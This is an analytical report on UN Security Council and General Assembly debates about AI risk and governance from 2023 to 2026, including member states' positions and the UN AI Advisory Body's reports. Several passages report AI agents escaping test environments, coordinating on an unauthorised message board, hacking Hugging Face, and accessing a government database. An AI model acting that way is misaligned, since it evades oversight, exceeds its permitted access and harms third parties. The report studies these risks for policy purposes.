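| United Kingdom | AI could aid states and others seeking weapons of mass destruction | Deterrence; accountability for lethal decisions | Human rights, privacy, disinformation | AI could help deliver the Goals | Four principles, existing forums, a safety summit |
| Japan | – | Responsible, transparent and lawful use | Democratic values; AI not "a tool for rulers" | – | Wide participation in rule-making; talks on autonomous weapons |
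| Mozambique | Models beyond their creators' control | – | Privacy | Unequal data, computing power, electricity and skills | A treaty if evidence of existential risk emerges; privacy law; shared know-how |
| United Arab Emirates | – | AI should help to calm conflicts | Bias against women, girls and people with disabilities | Room for emerging countries to innovate | Agreed rules soon, without overregulation |
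| China | Risks "beyond human control" | No pursuit of military hegemony; no autonomous killing | Data privacy, social inequality | Equal access and more say for developing countries | UN-led principles, testing, a "pause button" |
| United States | – | A human chain of command | Bias, censorship, repression | AI can speed up progress on the Goals | Its political declaration on military AI; voluntary guidelines |
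| Brazil | AI-designed poisons and pathogens; AI linked to nuclear weapons | Meaningful human control | Bias; compliance with human rights law | "Existing inequalities", in a passage by ChatGPT | Norms on autonomous weapons; talks in the General Assembly |
| Switzerland | – | Prohibitions and limits on autonomous weapons | Gender and other stereotypes | – | A common framework; existing international law |
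| Ghana | A comparison with technologies that can cause global disaster | Autonomous weapons and arms races | Human rights at the core of ethics | Gains in medicine, farming and trade | Voluntary exchange of information on military AI; principles for peaceful use |
| France | – | A framework for autonomous weapons | Election interference | Climate and the Goals | UN standards; European rules |
| Ecuador | AI linked to nuclear weapons; the alignment problem | A ban on autonomous weapons without sufficient human control | Discrimination, mass surveillance | The digital divide | A legally binding international framework |
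| Malta | – | A ban on lethal autonomous weapons | Discriminatory decisions; privacy in policing | AI can help achieve the Goals | A global agreement on common standards |
| Gabon | – | Peacekeeping | – | Jobs, rebuilding after war, local skills | A UN regulatory framework with controls; national rules |
| Albania | AI-designed biological weapons | Autonomous weapons, cyberweapons | Discrimination by race, sex, age or disability | – | Updated rules and safeguards, national and international |
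| Russia | – | Leave it to existing expert groups | Censorship and hate speech on Western platforms | The digital divide, with figures | Regulation by states; no supranational oversight |

### The members that spoke of catastrophe

Mozambique came closest to asking for a treaty on existential risk. Its deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, said that some models already had capabilities beyond their creators' understanding and control, and compared the situation to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. He also described AI models as "self-programming machines" in a continuous loop of self-improvement, which was not true of the systems of 2023. He proposed that governments negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor the use of AI if "credible evidence emerges" that it poses an existential risk.

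The United Nations press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, omits Mozambique's condition that there first be credible evidence of existential risk. In the summary, Mozambique appears to say that such evidence already exists and that an agreement is needed now. The verbatim record is the better source. The proposal as Gonçalves made it avoids a treaty against a danger that may be imaginary, but it leaves open who would judge the evidence. It could also take effect too late. States had discussed autonomous weapons for years and had agreed on little beyond eleven principles, so negotiations that began only after clear evidence of existential risk might not finish in time.

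China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called safety "the bottom line". He wanted risk-warning systems, testing throughout the life of an AI system, and an assurance that humankind could "press the pause button at critical moments". He did not say who would decide to pause, but he probably had national authorities in mind, because he also wanted each country to build a system of governance that suited its own conditions. A pause ordered by one country would not bind developers in another.

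Zhang also complained that certain developed countries, which he did not name, were forming "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing other countries' technological development. He probably had in mind the American limits on exports of advanced chips to China, in force since October 2022, and perhaps the G7 too. China's position clearly served its own interests, since it called for caution about the technology and for an end to restrictions on China's access to it. The two demands can still be consistent, because a government may believe both that AI is dangerous and that its rivals should not be the only ones to have it.

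Ecuador was the only member to name the alignment problem, AI researchers' term for the difficulty of making a system pursue the goals people intend. Its ambassador, Hernán Pérez Loose, asked how to ensure that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us", and said that Einstein, Oppenheimer and von Neumann had faced the same question. He considered ethical principles "indispensable but not sufficient" and called for a legally binding international framework. This was the firmest remedy anyone proposed, but he gave details only for autonomous weapons, which he would prohibit where people could not exercise enough control.

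Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, read out an opening paragraph and then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. Later he gave "a very stern warning" about AI and weapons of mass destruction. He said that AI-assisted computers could reportedly develop new poisonous compounds in hours and design new pathogens, and that nobody should allow a link between AI and nuclear weapons. He still thought it premature to see AI mainly as a security matter, because its largest effects would probably come from peaceful uses, and he preferred the General Assembly for long-term discussion.

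James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, opened the meeting as its chair and also spoke for Britain. He said AI could aid the "reckless quest for weapons of mass destruction" by states and others, and could also help stop it. He did not mention extinction or the warnings about more general AI that his officials had put in the concept note.

Albania's ambassador, Ferit Hoxha, described people who warned of a threat to civilisation as "more alarmist", though he agreed that the speed of AI's development rightly raised serious questions and listed advanced biological weapons among the dangers. It is unclear whether Ghana's representative, Harold Agyeman, was warning of a threat on that scale. He said that AI must not repeat the risks of earlier technologies that could "unleash disaster of global proportions", and cited nuclear weapons to explain why autonomous weapons would start an arms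 race. He did not describe how AI itself would cause such a disaster.

### Disinformation, rights and development

The most common worry was disinformation, which thirteen of the fifteen members mentioned. Brazil and Ecuador did not, though both had spoken plainly about weapons of mass destruction. Several members were accusing one another of spreading disinformation. France's ambassador, Nicolas de Rivière, cited campaigns in Mali and the Central African Republic and those accompanying Russia's war against Ukraine.

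The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, concentrated on disinformation, bias, cyberoperations and human rights abuses. His clearest demand was that "no Member State should use AI to censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". He also asked governments to endorse an American declaration that would keep military use of AI accountable to a human chain of command. He did not mention biological weapons or loss of control, but their omission from a short speech is poor evidence that his government was not worried about them. Three days later, the White House published commitments in which AI companies promised to watch for both.

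Ten members used the term "human rights", including Brazil, Ecuador, Ghana and Mozambique, so the concern extended beyond Western states. The other five, China, Russia, France, Gabon and the United Arab Emirates, did not, though the Emirati minister, Omran Sharaf, warned that AI could undo decades of progress against discrimination, particularly against women and girls. China came closest to the subject when it raised concerns about data privacy and social inequality. Japan's state minister for foreign affairs, Shunsuke Takei, made democratic values and human rights the first of his two points.

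Sharaf was also the member most worried about overregulation. He wanted governments to agree on rules "before it is too late", with mechanisms to prevent AI tools from spreading hatred and false information. But he warned that overly rigid rules, which he did not define, would hinder research in emerging countries and therefore their growth.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, gave the most detailed account of the digital divide. He said that 89 percent of people in Europe had internet access, compared with 25 percent in low-income countries, and that a smartphone in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa cost more than 40 percent of an average monthly income. He argued that the wealth from digital technology went to a handful of platforms and states, and that the same would happen with AI. He also accused the West of manipulating what people see on social networks. He said that states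 should regulate AI themselves and that Russia would oppose any supranational oversight body.

Polyanskiy had asked a chatbot whether AI was a threat to international peace and security. It replied that AI could pose certain threats, and gave cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation as examples. He read this answer to the Council and said that "artificial intelligence agrees with us" that any general connection between AI and international peace and security was somewhat artificial, although the answer was nearly the opposite of that view.

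Gonçalves of Mozambique pointed out that AI depends on data, computing power, electricity, skills and infrastructure, which countries have in very unequal amounts. He asked advanced countries to share their knowledge through a global digital pact. Gabon's representative added that the benefits of AI in peacekeeping would disappear when foreign troops left unless local people had learned to use and maintain the technology. China, Ecuador and Russia also spoke of closing the gap between countries, but no member promised money or computing power to do so.

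### Rich and poor, West and China

The speeches do not fit the common assumption among diplomats and commentators that rich countries worry about distant catastrophes while poorer ones want development. Of the seven rich countries among the fifteen members (Britain, France, Japan, Malta, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and the United States), only Britain raised catastrophic risk. Of the other eight, China, Brazil, Ecuador, Albania and Mozambique raised it, Gabon and Russia did not, and Ghana is a borderline case. Mozambique, by far the poorest member, spoke of existential risk and of the shortage of electricity in the same speech.

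Political alliances also explain little about which countries raised catastrophic risk. Britain and China did, but the United States and France did not, and neither did Russia, which often votes with China.

These numbers are too small to show that poorer countries generally care more about catastrophe. Each member spoke for a few minutes on a subject Britain chose, and a single adviser may have decided whether to include a paragraph on pathogens. In October, France, Japan and the United States accepted the Hiroshima code, which mentions biological weapons and self-replication. The debate is better evidence that the concern extended beyond one group of countries. A proposal to reduce catastrophic risk could have found supporters in Africa, Latin America, Europe and China.

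Zeng suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security, but the meeting ended without a vote or decision on it. The Council held another debate on AI in September 2025. In *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, Lammy, speaking as Britain's deputy prime minister, told the Council that superintelligence was now "on the horizon". According to the United Nations, an expert who briefed the members listed the loss of human control among the risks.

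## Security Council or General Assembly: the dispute over where AI belongs

At the debate of 18 July 2023, some members doubted that the Security Council should deal with AI at all. Brazil, Russia and Ghana thought the main work belonged elsewhere, while Switzerland, Malta, Albania and the United States wanted the Council to keep a role. The choice was between the Council, which can make binding decisions, and the General Assembly, which includes every UN member state.

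### The case against the Council

Brazil's ambassador said AI began as a mostly civilian technology and asked members "not to overly securitize the topic" by concentrating discussion in the Council. Securitising a subject means treating it mainly as a threat to peace, which moves it to security bodies and away from people who work on health, trade or rights. He offered a better model in the Assembly's working group on cybersecurity, which is open to all states and had made gradual progress despite bad relations among the great powers. He still wanted the Council to be ready to respond to incidents involving AI.

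Russia went further and saw no demonstrated link between AI as such and threats to peace. Its representative said Britain's concept note listed a "disparate set of technological trends" that could apply to any subject. He said scientists should first establish what the risks were and how large, which would probably take years. Expert groups were already discussing autonomous weapons and cybersecurity, and he thought duplicating their work in the Council would be counterproductive.

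Ghana's representative said that developing principles for AI should not be "the preserve of the Security Council", because all UN members had an equal stake in the result and because AI would be difficult to limit without a global consensus.

Brazil's premise is true, but it does not rule out a role for the Council. As Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) explains, the UN Charter covers the effects of an action, not the technology behind it. In 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security, although a virus is not a weapon and most work on disease has nothing to do with the Council. An epidemic that someone started with AI's help would be at least as strong a case for Council involvement. Brazil's warning against concentrating the debate in the Council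 is more persuasive, because doing so would leave little room for rights or development.

Russia's claim about evidence was weak for misuse, since Guterres had just told the Council that AI-enabled cyberattacks were already hitting UN operations. It was much fairer for loss of control, of which there were few real examples in 2023. But the argument about duplication fails for loss of control. One of the expert groups dealt with autonomous weapons and the other with how states behave online, so neither was responsible for considering a company's AI system that escapes its makers' control.

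Ghana's point is the hardest to answer because Africa had three of the Security Council's fifteen seats in 2023 and no veto, yet a binding decision would have applied to the whole continent. But a text that every African state supported would do little about the most dangerous systems if the United States and China ignored it.

### The case for a role

Switzerland, Malta and Albania mainly wanted early warning. Switzerland's ambassador said the Council had a responsibility to "proactively monitor" AI and the threats it might pose, Malta's spoke of an "anticipatory role", and Albania's thought the Council had a role in assessing the risks. The American representative wanted members to keep discussing "when and how to take action" against governments or armed groups that misused AI. China stressed the participation of all countries, but it too suggested that the Council study how AI affects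 conflicts.

The two sides were closer than they sounded, since Brazil accepted that the Council might have to respond to incidents and Switzerland wanted the Council to take guidance from the Assembly on the legal framework. They disagreed over whether the Council should get involved before something went wrong. In most conflicts the Council can wait for a crisis and still do some good, but it may have nothing useful left to decide once a pathogen has been released or a system is beyond human control.

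However, early warning is a poor reason to choose the Council over the Assembly. The Assembly could ask scientists to watch for the same dangers, and more governments would trust their findings. The better argument for the Council is that it can respond to a warning by imposing binding obligations on states, but only the United States came close to making this argument.

### Binding rules and the veto

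The most useful precedent is resolution 1540 of 2004, in which the Council ordered every state to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It applied to all UN members, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join. At the Council's debate in September 2025, Morocco suggested a similar approach to AI capabilities in the hands of such groups. Such a resolution could, for instance, require governments to make developers protect their model weights from theft, which is only voluntary under the Hiroshima code.

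Under Article 34 of the Charter, the Security Council may investigate any situation that might lead to friction between states. Article 41 lets it order the interruption of "means of communication", which some lawyers think could include digital networks.

Any permanent member of the Security Council could veto a binding measure. The United States and China might both accept a rule against terrorist use of AI, since it would require little of them, but neither is likely to accept one that restrains its own companies or armed forces.

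According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), Australia's prime minister disclosed in September 2026 that an agent built by OpenAI, an American company, had accessed a government database of health statistics. If Australia had asked the Council to order restrictions on the company, the United States could have vetoed them. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but members seldom insist on this, and the result would usually be only a recommendation. The Council can therefore act more easily against small groups than against the countries where loss of control is most likely to begin.

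Statements by the Council's president are not binding, but they need the consent of all fifteen members, so elected members can block them as well as permanent ones. The Assembly usually adopts texts without a vote, and the need for consensus weakens them in a similar way, but the Assembly can vote if talks fail.

The Stimson Center, an American think tank, saw some irony in giving responsibility for AI, which changes faster than diplomats can agree, to the Security Council, whose permanent membership reflects the world of 1945. That is a fair criticism of the Council, but the General Assembly cannot make binding rules.

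### Zeng's working group

At the July 2023 debate, Zeng made a more modest proposal for a working group on AI for peace and security, which would study near-term and long-term dangers. He thought experts could work more flexibly than ambassadors and would agree more easily on scientific and technical points. The experts would then help Council members make decisions.

This answers part of Russia's objection, because the group could have supplied the missing scientific assessment. It also suits the Council, whose membership changes every year and whose members mostly lack technical staff. But Zeng was probably too hopeful about agreement, since AI researchers disagree sharply about loss of control. Russia's complaint was also partly about the Council's authority, which expertise would not settle.

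The Council did not set up the group. In its 2026 study, Security Council Report recommended something similar, an informal expert group on technology, peace and security that would also cover cyber threats. Interested members could start one without a resolution or everyone's consent. Britain started one on the protection of civilians in 2009, and Germany and others started one on climate in 2020. The civilians group hears UN briefings, mostly before the Council renews the mandates of UN missions, and does not negotiate texts. This design avoids the veto, but participation is voluntary, so the governments whose conduct most needs explaining could stay away.

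The Council still lacked structured access to technical expertise in September 2026, when the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* put this first among five gaps in the Council's handling of AI. The paper judged the permanent members too far from agreement to create a dedicated body, so it recommended regular briefings and better use of existing experts.

### The Council's later meetings

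Since the July 2023 debate, the Council has returned to AI mostly when the member holding the monthly presidency chose the subject. AI is not a standing item on its agenda. Some of the meetings were informal "Arria-formula" meetings, which members can call to hear from outsiders and which do not lead to formal decisions.

| Date | Convener | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2023 | Albania and the United Arab Emirates | Arria-formula | AI, hate speech and disinformation |
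| 21 October 2024 | Switzerland | Formal briefing | Scientific developments in general |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Formal briefing | AI and international peace and security |
| 4 April 2025 | Greece, with France and South Korea | Arria-formula | Safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI |
| 24–26 September 2025 | South Korea | Open debate | AI and international peace and security |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Ministerial briefing | Risks of the most advanced AI |

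Only the Swiss meeting in October 2024 produced a text, and it was not specifically about AI. In a presidential statement, the Council committed itself to "take into account scientific advances more systematically" where they affect peace and security. Earlier drafts apparently went further, encouraging the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in reports on particular conflicts and mentioning expert advice and partnerships with scientists. Negotiators removed all of this, along with a reference to anticipating the effects of new science. Switzerland and Zeng had asked for early warning and expert advice in 2023, so the cuts show how little of either programme the fifteen members could accept, even in a non-binding text.

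Loss of control came up more often in later meetings. In December 2024 Guterres told members that humanity's fate must never be left to an algorithm, but he was mainly arguing for human control of weapons. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea chaired the open debate of September 2025, the Council's first on AI in which non-members could also speak. According to the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, speakers warned that the misuse or weaponisation of AI could threaten humanity's existence. Slovenia wanted regular briefings from the Secretary-General, while Russia again questioned how AI as a broad subject fitted the Council's mandate.

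The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The UN's scientific panel on AI had just described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody died, and the incident fell far short of a permanent loss of control, but it made Russia's 2023 claim that AI's connection to security was artificial much harder to defend.

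The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke. Sam Altman of OpenAI said "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic called AI a possible risk to all of humanity if people managed it badly. He wanted governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked governments to license the most advanced systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

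France made the legal case for discussing AI in the Security Council. It argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's purview. This argument is narrower than the companies' warnings, and it fits the Council better because the danger comes from people whom governments can punish.

The countries' positions had changed since 2023, some of them considerably. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the companies that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, whereas his predecessor in 2023 had not mentioned extinction or loss of control. The United States had wanted to discuss when the Council should act, but now the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global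 governance. Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that Russia's representative agreed that humans must keep control of AI but wanted each state to decide its own controls. China called for cooperation and equal weight for development and security.

There is no sign that the meeting led to a resolution or a presidential statement, and the American position alone would have been enough to prevent one on global rules. In the same period, the United States and China, the two governments whose consent the Council needs most, found it easier to make a narrow agreement on AI incidents directly with each other.

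Members also held an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026 about using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts, and met on 24 November to discuss AI, drones and the changing nature of war. At the November meeting, Guterres said that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The Council has discussed autonomous weapons more consistently than AI systems that escape human control, partly because delegations have been arguing about these weapons for years.

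### The Assembly's two resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI within a year of the July 2023 debate, both without a vote. Its first resolution devoted to AI, adopted on 21 March 2024, dealt with safe, secure and trustworthy systems for sustainable development. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The second, adopted on 1 July, dealt with helping countries build the capacity to use AI. China led it, with more than 140 sponsors and American support.

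These numbers seem to support Brazil's view of the Assembly, since rivals that could agree on almost nothing in the Council sponsored or supported each other's texts there. But both resolutions cover only AI "in the non-military domain", which leaves out the part of the subject on which Washington and Beijing most distrust each other.

The Assembly's March resolution was firmest on human rights, calling on states not to use, or to stop using, AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. It also encouraged testing before release and warned of bias, invasions of privacy, accidents and malicious actors. It did not mention weapons of mass destruction, loss of control or extinction, although governments at the Bletchley summit had warned of catastrophic harm four months earlier. "Accidents" could include a runaway system, but the resolution does not require governments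 to read the word that way.

The July resolution is almost entirely about development. The Assembly asked richer countries to help poorer ones with skills, infrastructure and access to technology, and called for an open and non-discriminatory business environment. That phrase let China repeat, in words the United States could accept, a complaint about technology restrictions that it had made to the Council a year earlier. The resolution recognized what poorer countries lacked but attached no money or deadlines, and it also left out catastrophic risk.

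The Assembly took up military AI separately in a resolution of 24 December 2024, on the basis that international law applies to military AI systems throughout their life cycle, and has since established recurring discussions. These steps weaken the idea that the Council handles security and the Assembly everything else. The UN's handling of small arms is a closer model. The Assembly called a conference that agreed a programme of action in 2001, and the Council wrote controls into its arms embargoes for particular countries. Even there, the Council adopted its first general resolution on small arms fourteen years after its first debate on them.

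Expert advice has also come through the General Assembly. Bengio spoke to the Council in September 2026 as co-chair of the scientific panel that the Assembly had created the year before. The Council thus heard from a standing group of AI experts, as Zeng had wanted, but the group belonged to the Assembly and France had invited it.

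## The UN advisory body on AI and its two reports

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, an earlier expert group, proposed the scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs. Guterres had suggested an advisory body in 2020, in a plan for cooperation on digital technology, but did not set one up until October 2023. It published an interim report that December and a final one in September 2024.

### The members and their mandate

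The UN called for candidates in August 2023. Governments could nominate people, and anyone could apply. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a set of slides from the UN AI Advisory Body, lists more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, while the United Nations reports over 2,000 nominations. Both numbers may be right if some people received several nominations. Guterres chose 39 people, who first met online on 27 October.

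The UN AI Advisory Body's members were to come from governments, companies, civil society and universities, balanced by gender, age, region and expertise, according to the terms of reference reprinted in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. The few members from large technology companies included Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and one executive each from Microsoft and Sony. Government members included the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates and the head of South Korea's data protection regulator. The academics and campaigners included the British computer scientist Wendy Hall and Nighat Dad, founder of the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan.

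Unlike the G7's working group, the body had members from China, Russia, Egypt, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa. The Chinese members included Yi Zeng, who had warned the Security Council in July about the risk of human extinction. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, also served on the body, so at least two members wanted attention paid to extreme risks.

Guterres asked the group to build a scientific consensus on AI's risks, help use AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, and strengthen international cooperation on governing it. The terms of reference required members to avoid duplicating the work of existing forums and to "fully respect" the prerogatives of countries, regions and industry in governing AI. The requirement to respect industry's prerogatives makes it awkward to propose binding rules for companies.

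Eleven governments, the EU, the international organisation of French-speaking countries and the Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic fund, supported the work with money or help in kind, as the UN's regular budget did not pay for it. The donors did not include the United States, China or any African or Latin American government.

In 2024 the members received more than 250 written submissions, held over 40 meetings with governments and others, and ran 18 "deep dives" that together drew more than 500 experts. The deep dives covered subjects such as education, agriculture, children, gender, faith, copyright and the future of work. Three sessions dealt with peace and security, but none was about loss of control.

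### The interim report

The interim report came out on 21 December 2023, less than two months after the body began work. In a United Nations press release, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), Artigas called for a framework that "respects human rights and hears the voice of all".

The UN AI Advisory Body's *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) set out five principles for any new institution:

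1. Govern AI inclusively, for the benefit of all.
2. Govern it in the public interest, which companies cannot secure by regulating themselves.
3. Develop rules for AI together with rules for data, and build "data commons", pools of data that many people can use.
4. Make governance universal, and involve companies, scientists and civil society as well as governments.
5. Anchor it in the UN Charter, international human rights law and agreed commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals.

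When the advisory body asked for comments, every kind of respondent, including companies, supported the fifth principle most strongly. This is encouraging, but the principle adds little to what UN member states had already promised.

The members also listed seven functions that an international system for governing AI would need to carry out, through one institution or several. They ordered the functions by "institutional hardness", a term they did not define but which roughly means how much authority each would require.

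1. Assess regularly where AI is heading and what its effects may be. The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments.
2. Make national and regional rules compatible, and ground them in international norms, through a framework that all UN members could endorse.
3. Develop and harmonise standards and frameworks for safety and risk management.
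4. Help people to develop and use AI for economic and social benefit, for instance by clarifying who is liable when something goes wrong.
5. Share skills, computing power, data and models in support of the Sustainable Development Goals.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses.
7. Hold states and companies to agreed norms, some of which might be legally binding.

The group estimated that it would take six to twelve months to set up scientific assessment and horizon scanning (watching for new risks), two to three years to negotiate norms, and three years to set up enforcement, verification and an emergency capacity with "off-switches". Three years from the interim report is December 2026, and the UN has no such emergency capacity.

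### Where the body put extinction and loss of control

The members sorted risks in two ways, first by source: technical flaws such as bias and invented facts, deliberate misuse such as deepfakes, people's relationship with machines, and "larger safety issues". The last group contains autonomous weapons, police surveillance with biometric data, and AI that nobody can control or contain. The members noted a concern that such AI might threaten humanity's existence, but added that people disagree about whether and how to assess the threat.

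They then sorted risks by who or what might be harmed, because they thought a complete list of AI's dangers would be "a fool's errand". The categories were individuals, groups, society, the economy, ecosystems, and values and norms. None of them includes extinction or loss of control. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers appear only under the life and safety of individuals, in a short reference to AI's interaction with defences against them.

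This method suits harms that fall more heavily on some people than on others. For instance, it makes officials think about job applicants rejected by a biased hiring system, whom they might overlook under a general heading such as "fairness". But a catastrophe that killed most people would not single out a vulnerable group, so the method tends to leave it out. The members could have fixed this by adding humanity as a whole to their list.

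They were much more direct about why the world needs the sixth function. They wrote that AI models could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and that nobody could rule out a rogue AI escaping control. They therefore wanted a global capability to monitor and respond to such dangers, with reporting practices modelled on those for nuclear safety and disease outbreaks. Elsewhere they borrowed the precautionary principle from environmental policy and warned that scientific uncertainty "should not lead to governance paralysis".

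The final report has less on these dangers. The members kept the classification by vulnerability, with some changes, and still left extinction out of it. They mentioned extinction as a fear of some people they had consulted, said they did not know what the future would hold, and chose to focus on near-term risks and opportunities. Loss of control appears as an example in their survey of experts and, among ideas for later debate, in a footnote suggesting a possible ban on developing uncontrollable systems. They discussed loss of control most fully as a possible reason to create an international AI agency, which they did not recommend for the time being.

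### What experts feared

Between 13 and 25 May 2024, the UN technology envoy's office polled 348 experts from 68 countries for the advisory body about their concerns over AI. Half were nationals of countries in the UN's Western group, which also includes Australia, Canada, Israel, Turkey and the United States. About a fifth came from Africa, slightly fewer from Asia and the Pacific, 9 percent from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 4 percent from Eastern Europe.

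The main question was how concerned respondents were that harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread in the next 18 months". Seventy-one percent were concerned or very concerned. The office then asked the same question about fourteen kinds of harm, on a five-point scale. The table gives the share who were concerned or very concerned about the six harms that worried them most and the two that worried them least.

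| Harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality, as a few people or firms control the technology | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities | 67% |
| State uses that harm individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
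| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | about 42% |
| Unintended interactions among several AI systems | about 38% |

Each of the six harms in between, which include human rights violations and damage to the environment, worried 52 to 61 percent of respondents. Only the two kinds of unintended harm worried fewer than half. The difference is even greater among those who were very concerned, at 51 percent for information and 16 percent for autonomous actions. The question about autonomous actions excluded autonomous weapons and gave loss of human control and deception by AI agents as examples.

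These results do not show that experts thought loss of control was a minor danger. The 18-month limit favours harms that had already begun, such as disinformation. Someone could expect no serious loss of control before the end of 2025 and still think it the worst danger of the following decade. The office also asked how concerned people were, which mixes how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and it did not ask about extinction. The 18 months ended in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments.

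The sample also has weaknesses. The envoy's office took names from its own contacts and the body's, including people who had attended the deep dives, then added others to improve regional balance. Someone who attends a UN discussion of children's rights or farming may worry about different things from a researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities. However, 127 respondents said they had technical expertise in training or developing AI, and they were somewhat less concerned than the others about most of the fourteen harms.

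More surprisingly, experts from outside the Western group were more concerned about autonomous actions than those within it, averaging 3.28 against 2.95 on the five-point scale. This was one of the widest regional gaps in the survey. The speeches in the Security Council had suggested the same pattern, and together with the survey they make it hard to argue that only rich countries care about losing control of AI.

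### The 118 countries left out

The members also found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states had taken part in none of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI treaty, the G7 ministers' statement of December 2023, and the declarations from the summits at Bletchley and Seoul.

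| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Size of group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |

At the other extreme, the seven members of the G7 were the only countries that had taken part in all seven initiatives. This is partly because one of the initiatives was the G7's own, so no other country could have joined all seven. Leaving it out would not change the count of 118 countries that had joined none, since every G7 member had also joined the other six.

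The sample left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the General Assembly's two resolutions of 2024, which all UN members could join in adopting. The omission is reasonable because the body's members were studying gaps outside the UN, but the figure does not mean that 118 countries had never agreed to anything on AI. The body's members also did not count a country as a participant merely because it belonged to the EU or the African Union. The count excludes the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which had only just begun. Including it would probably lower the total today.

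The count does not measure influence, since a small state that signed the Bletchley declaration may have had no more effect on its wording than one that did not attend. Participation also changed between meetings. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley text but not the ministerial statement at Seoul six months later.

Nevertheless, this is the best evidence for the complaint that a few countries were writing the rules for everyone. The body argued that exclusion makes rules less effective as well as unfair, because a rule against dangerous work protects nobody if a developer or data centre can move to a country that has agreed to nothing. The argument is good, but it applies much more strongly to countries where companies could train advanced models than to most of the 118, which lack the computers to do so.

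### The seven recommendations

The members published the final report on 19 September 2024, three days before heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact. They found three gaps in existing arrangements: too few countries took part, different efforts were not coordinated, and promises did not turn into results. They made seven recommendations to fill them.

The scientific panel was meant to narrow the gap between what companies and governments know, the problem Clark had described to the Security Council. The body proposed 30 to 50 experts, serving in a personal capacity for an initial three to five years. They would review existing research, doing little of their own, and publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. They would also publish a quarterly digest on how AI could help with the Sustainable Development Goals, and reports on new risks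 when needed.

The advisory body proposed the policy dialogue to include the 118 absent countries, because the UN had no regular meeting at which every state could discuss how to govern AI. The dialogue would meet twice a year, alongside existing UN events. One meeting could focus on opportunities and the other on risks. Governments would compare their policies, discuss the panel's findings and, if they chose, report incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.

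The standards exchange was meant to address inconsistencies between AI standards. The main international standards bodies had published 32 AI standards by 2021 and 117 by the middle of 2024, but they had no agreed definitions of words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". A company could truthfully call a product safe under one standard even if it would fail another. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems, and identify where new standards were needed, but the UN would not write them itself.

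The capacity development network would address the shortage of skills by linking training centres around the world, ideally with one or two in every region. The centres could provide teachers, computing power and data to researchers and social entrepreneurs. The network would also train officials, offer online courses and temporarily place promising people in universities or companies. The body thought every country needed people who understood what AI could and could not do, though not necessarily experts who could build models from scratch.

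The UN AI Advisory Body proposed a global fund for AI to pay for what the network could not. It noted that none of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters was in a developing country, though it admitted that this is a rough indicator because most such clusters are poorly suited to advanced AI. It estimated that the fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind. The fund would support small and medium-sized models, such as one that teaches farmers in their own language, and help build datasets that companies have no commercial reason to create.

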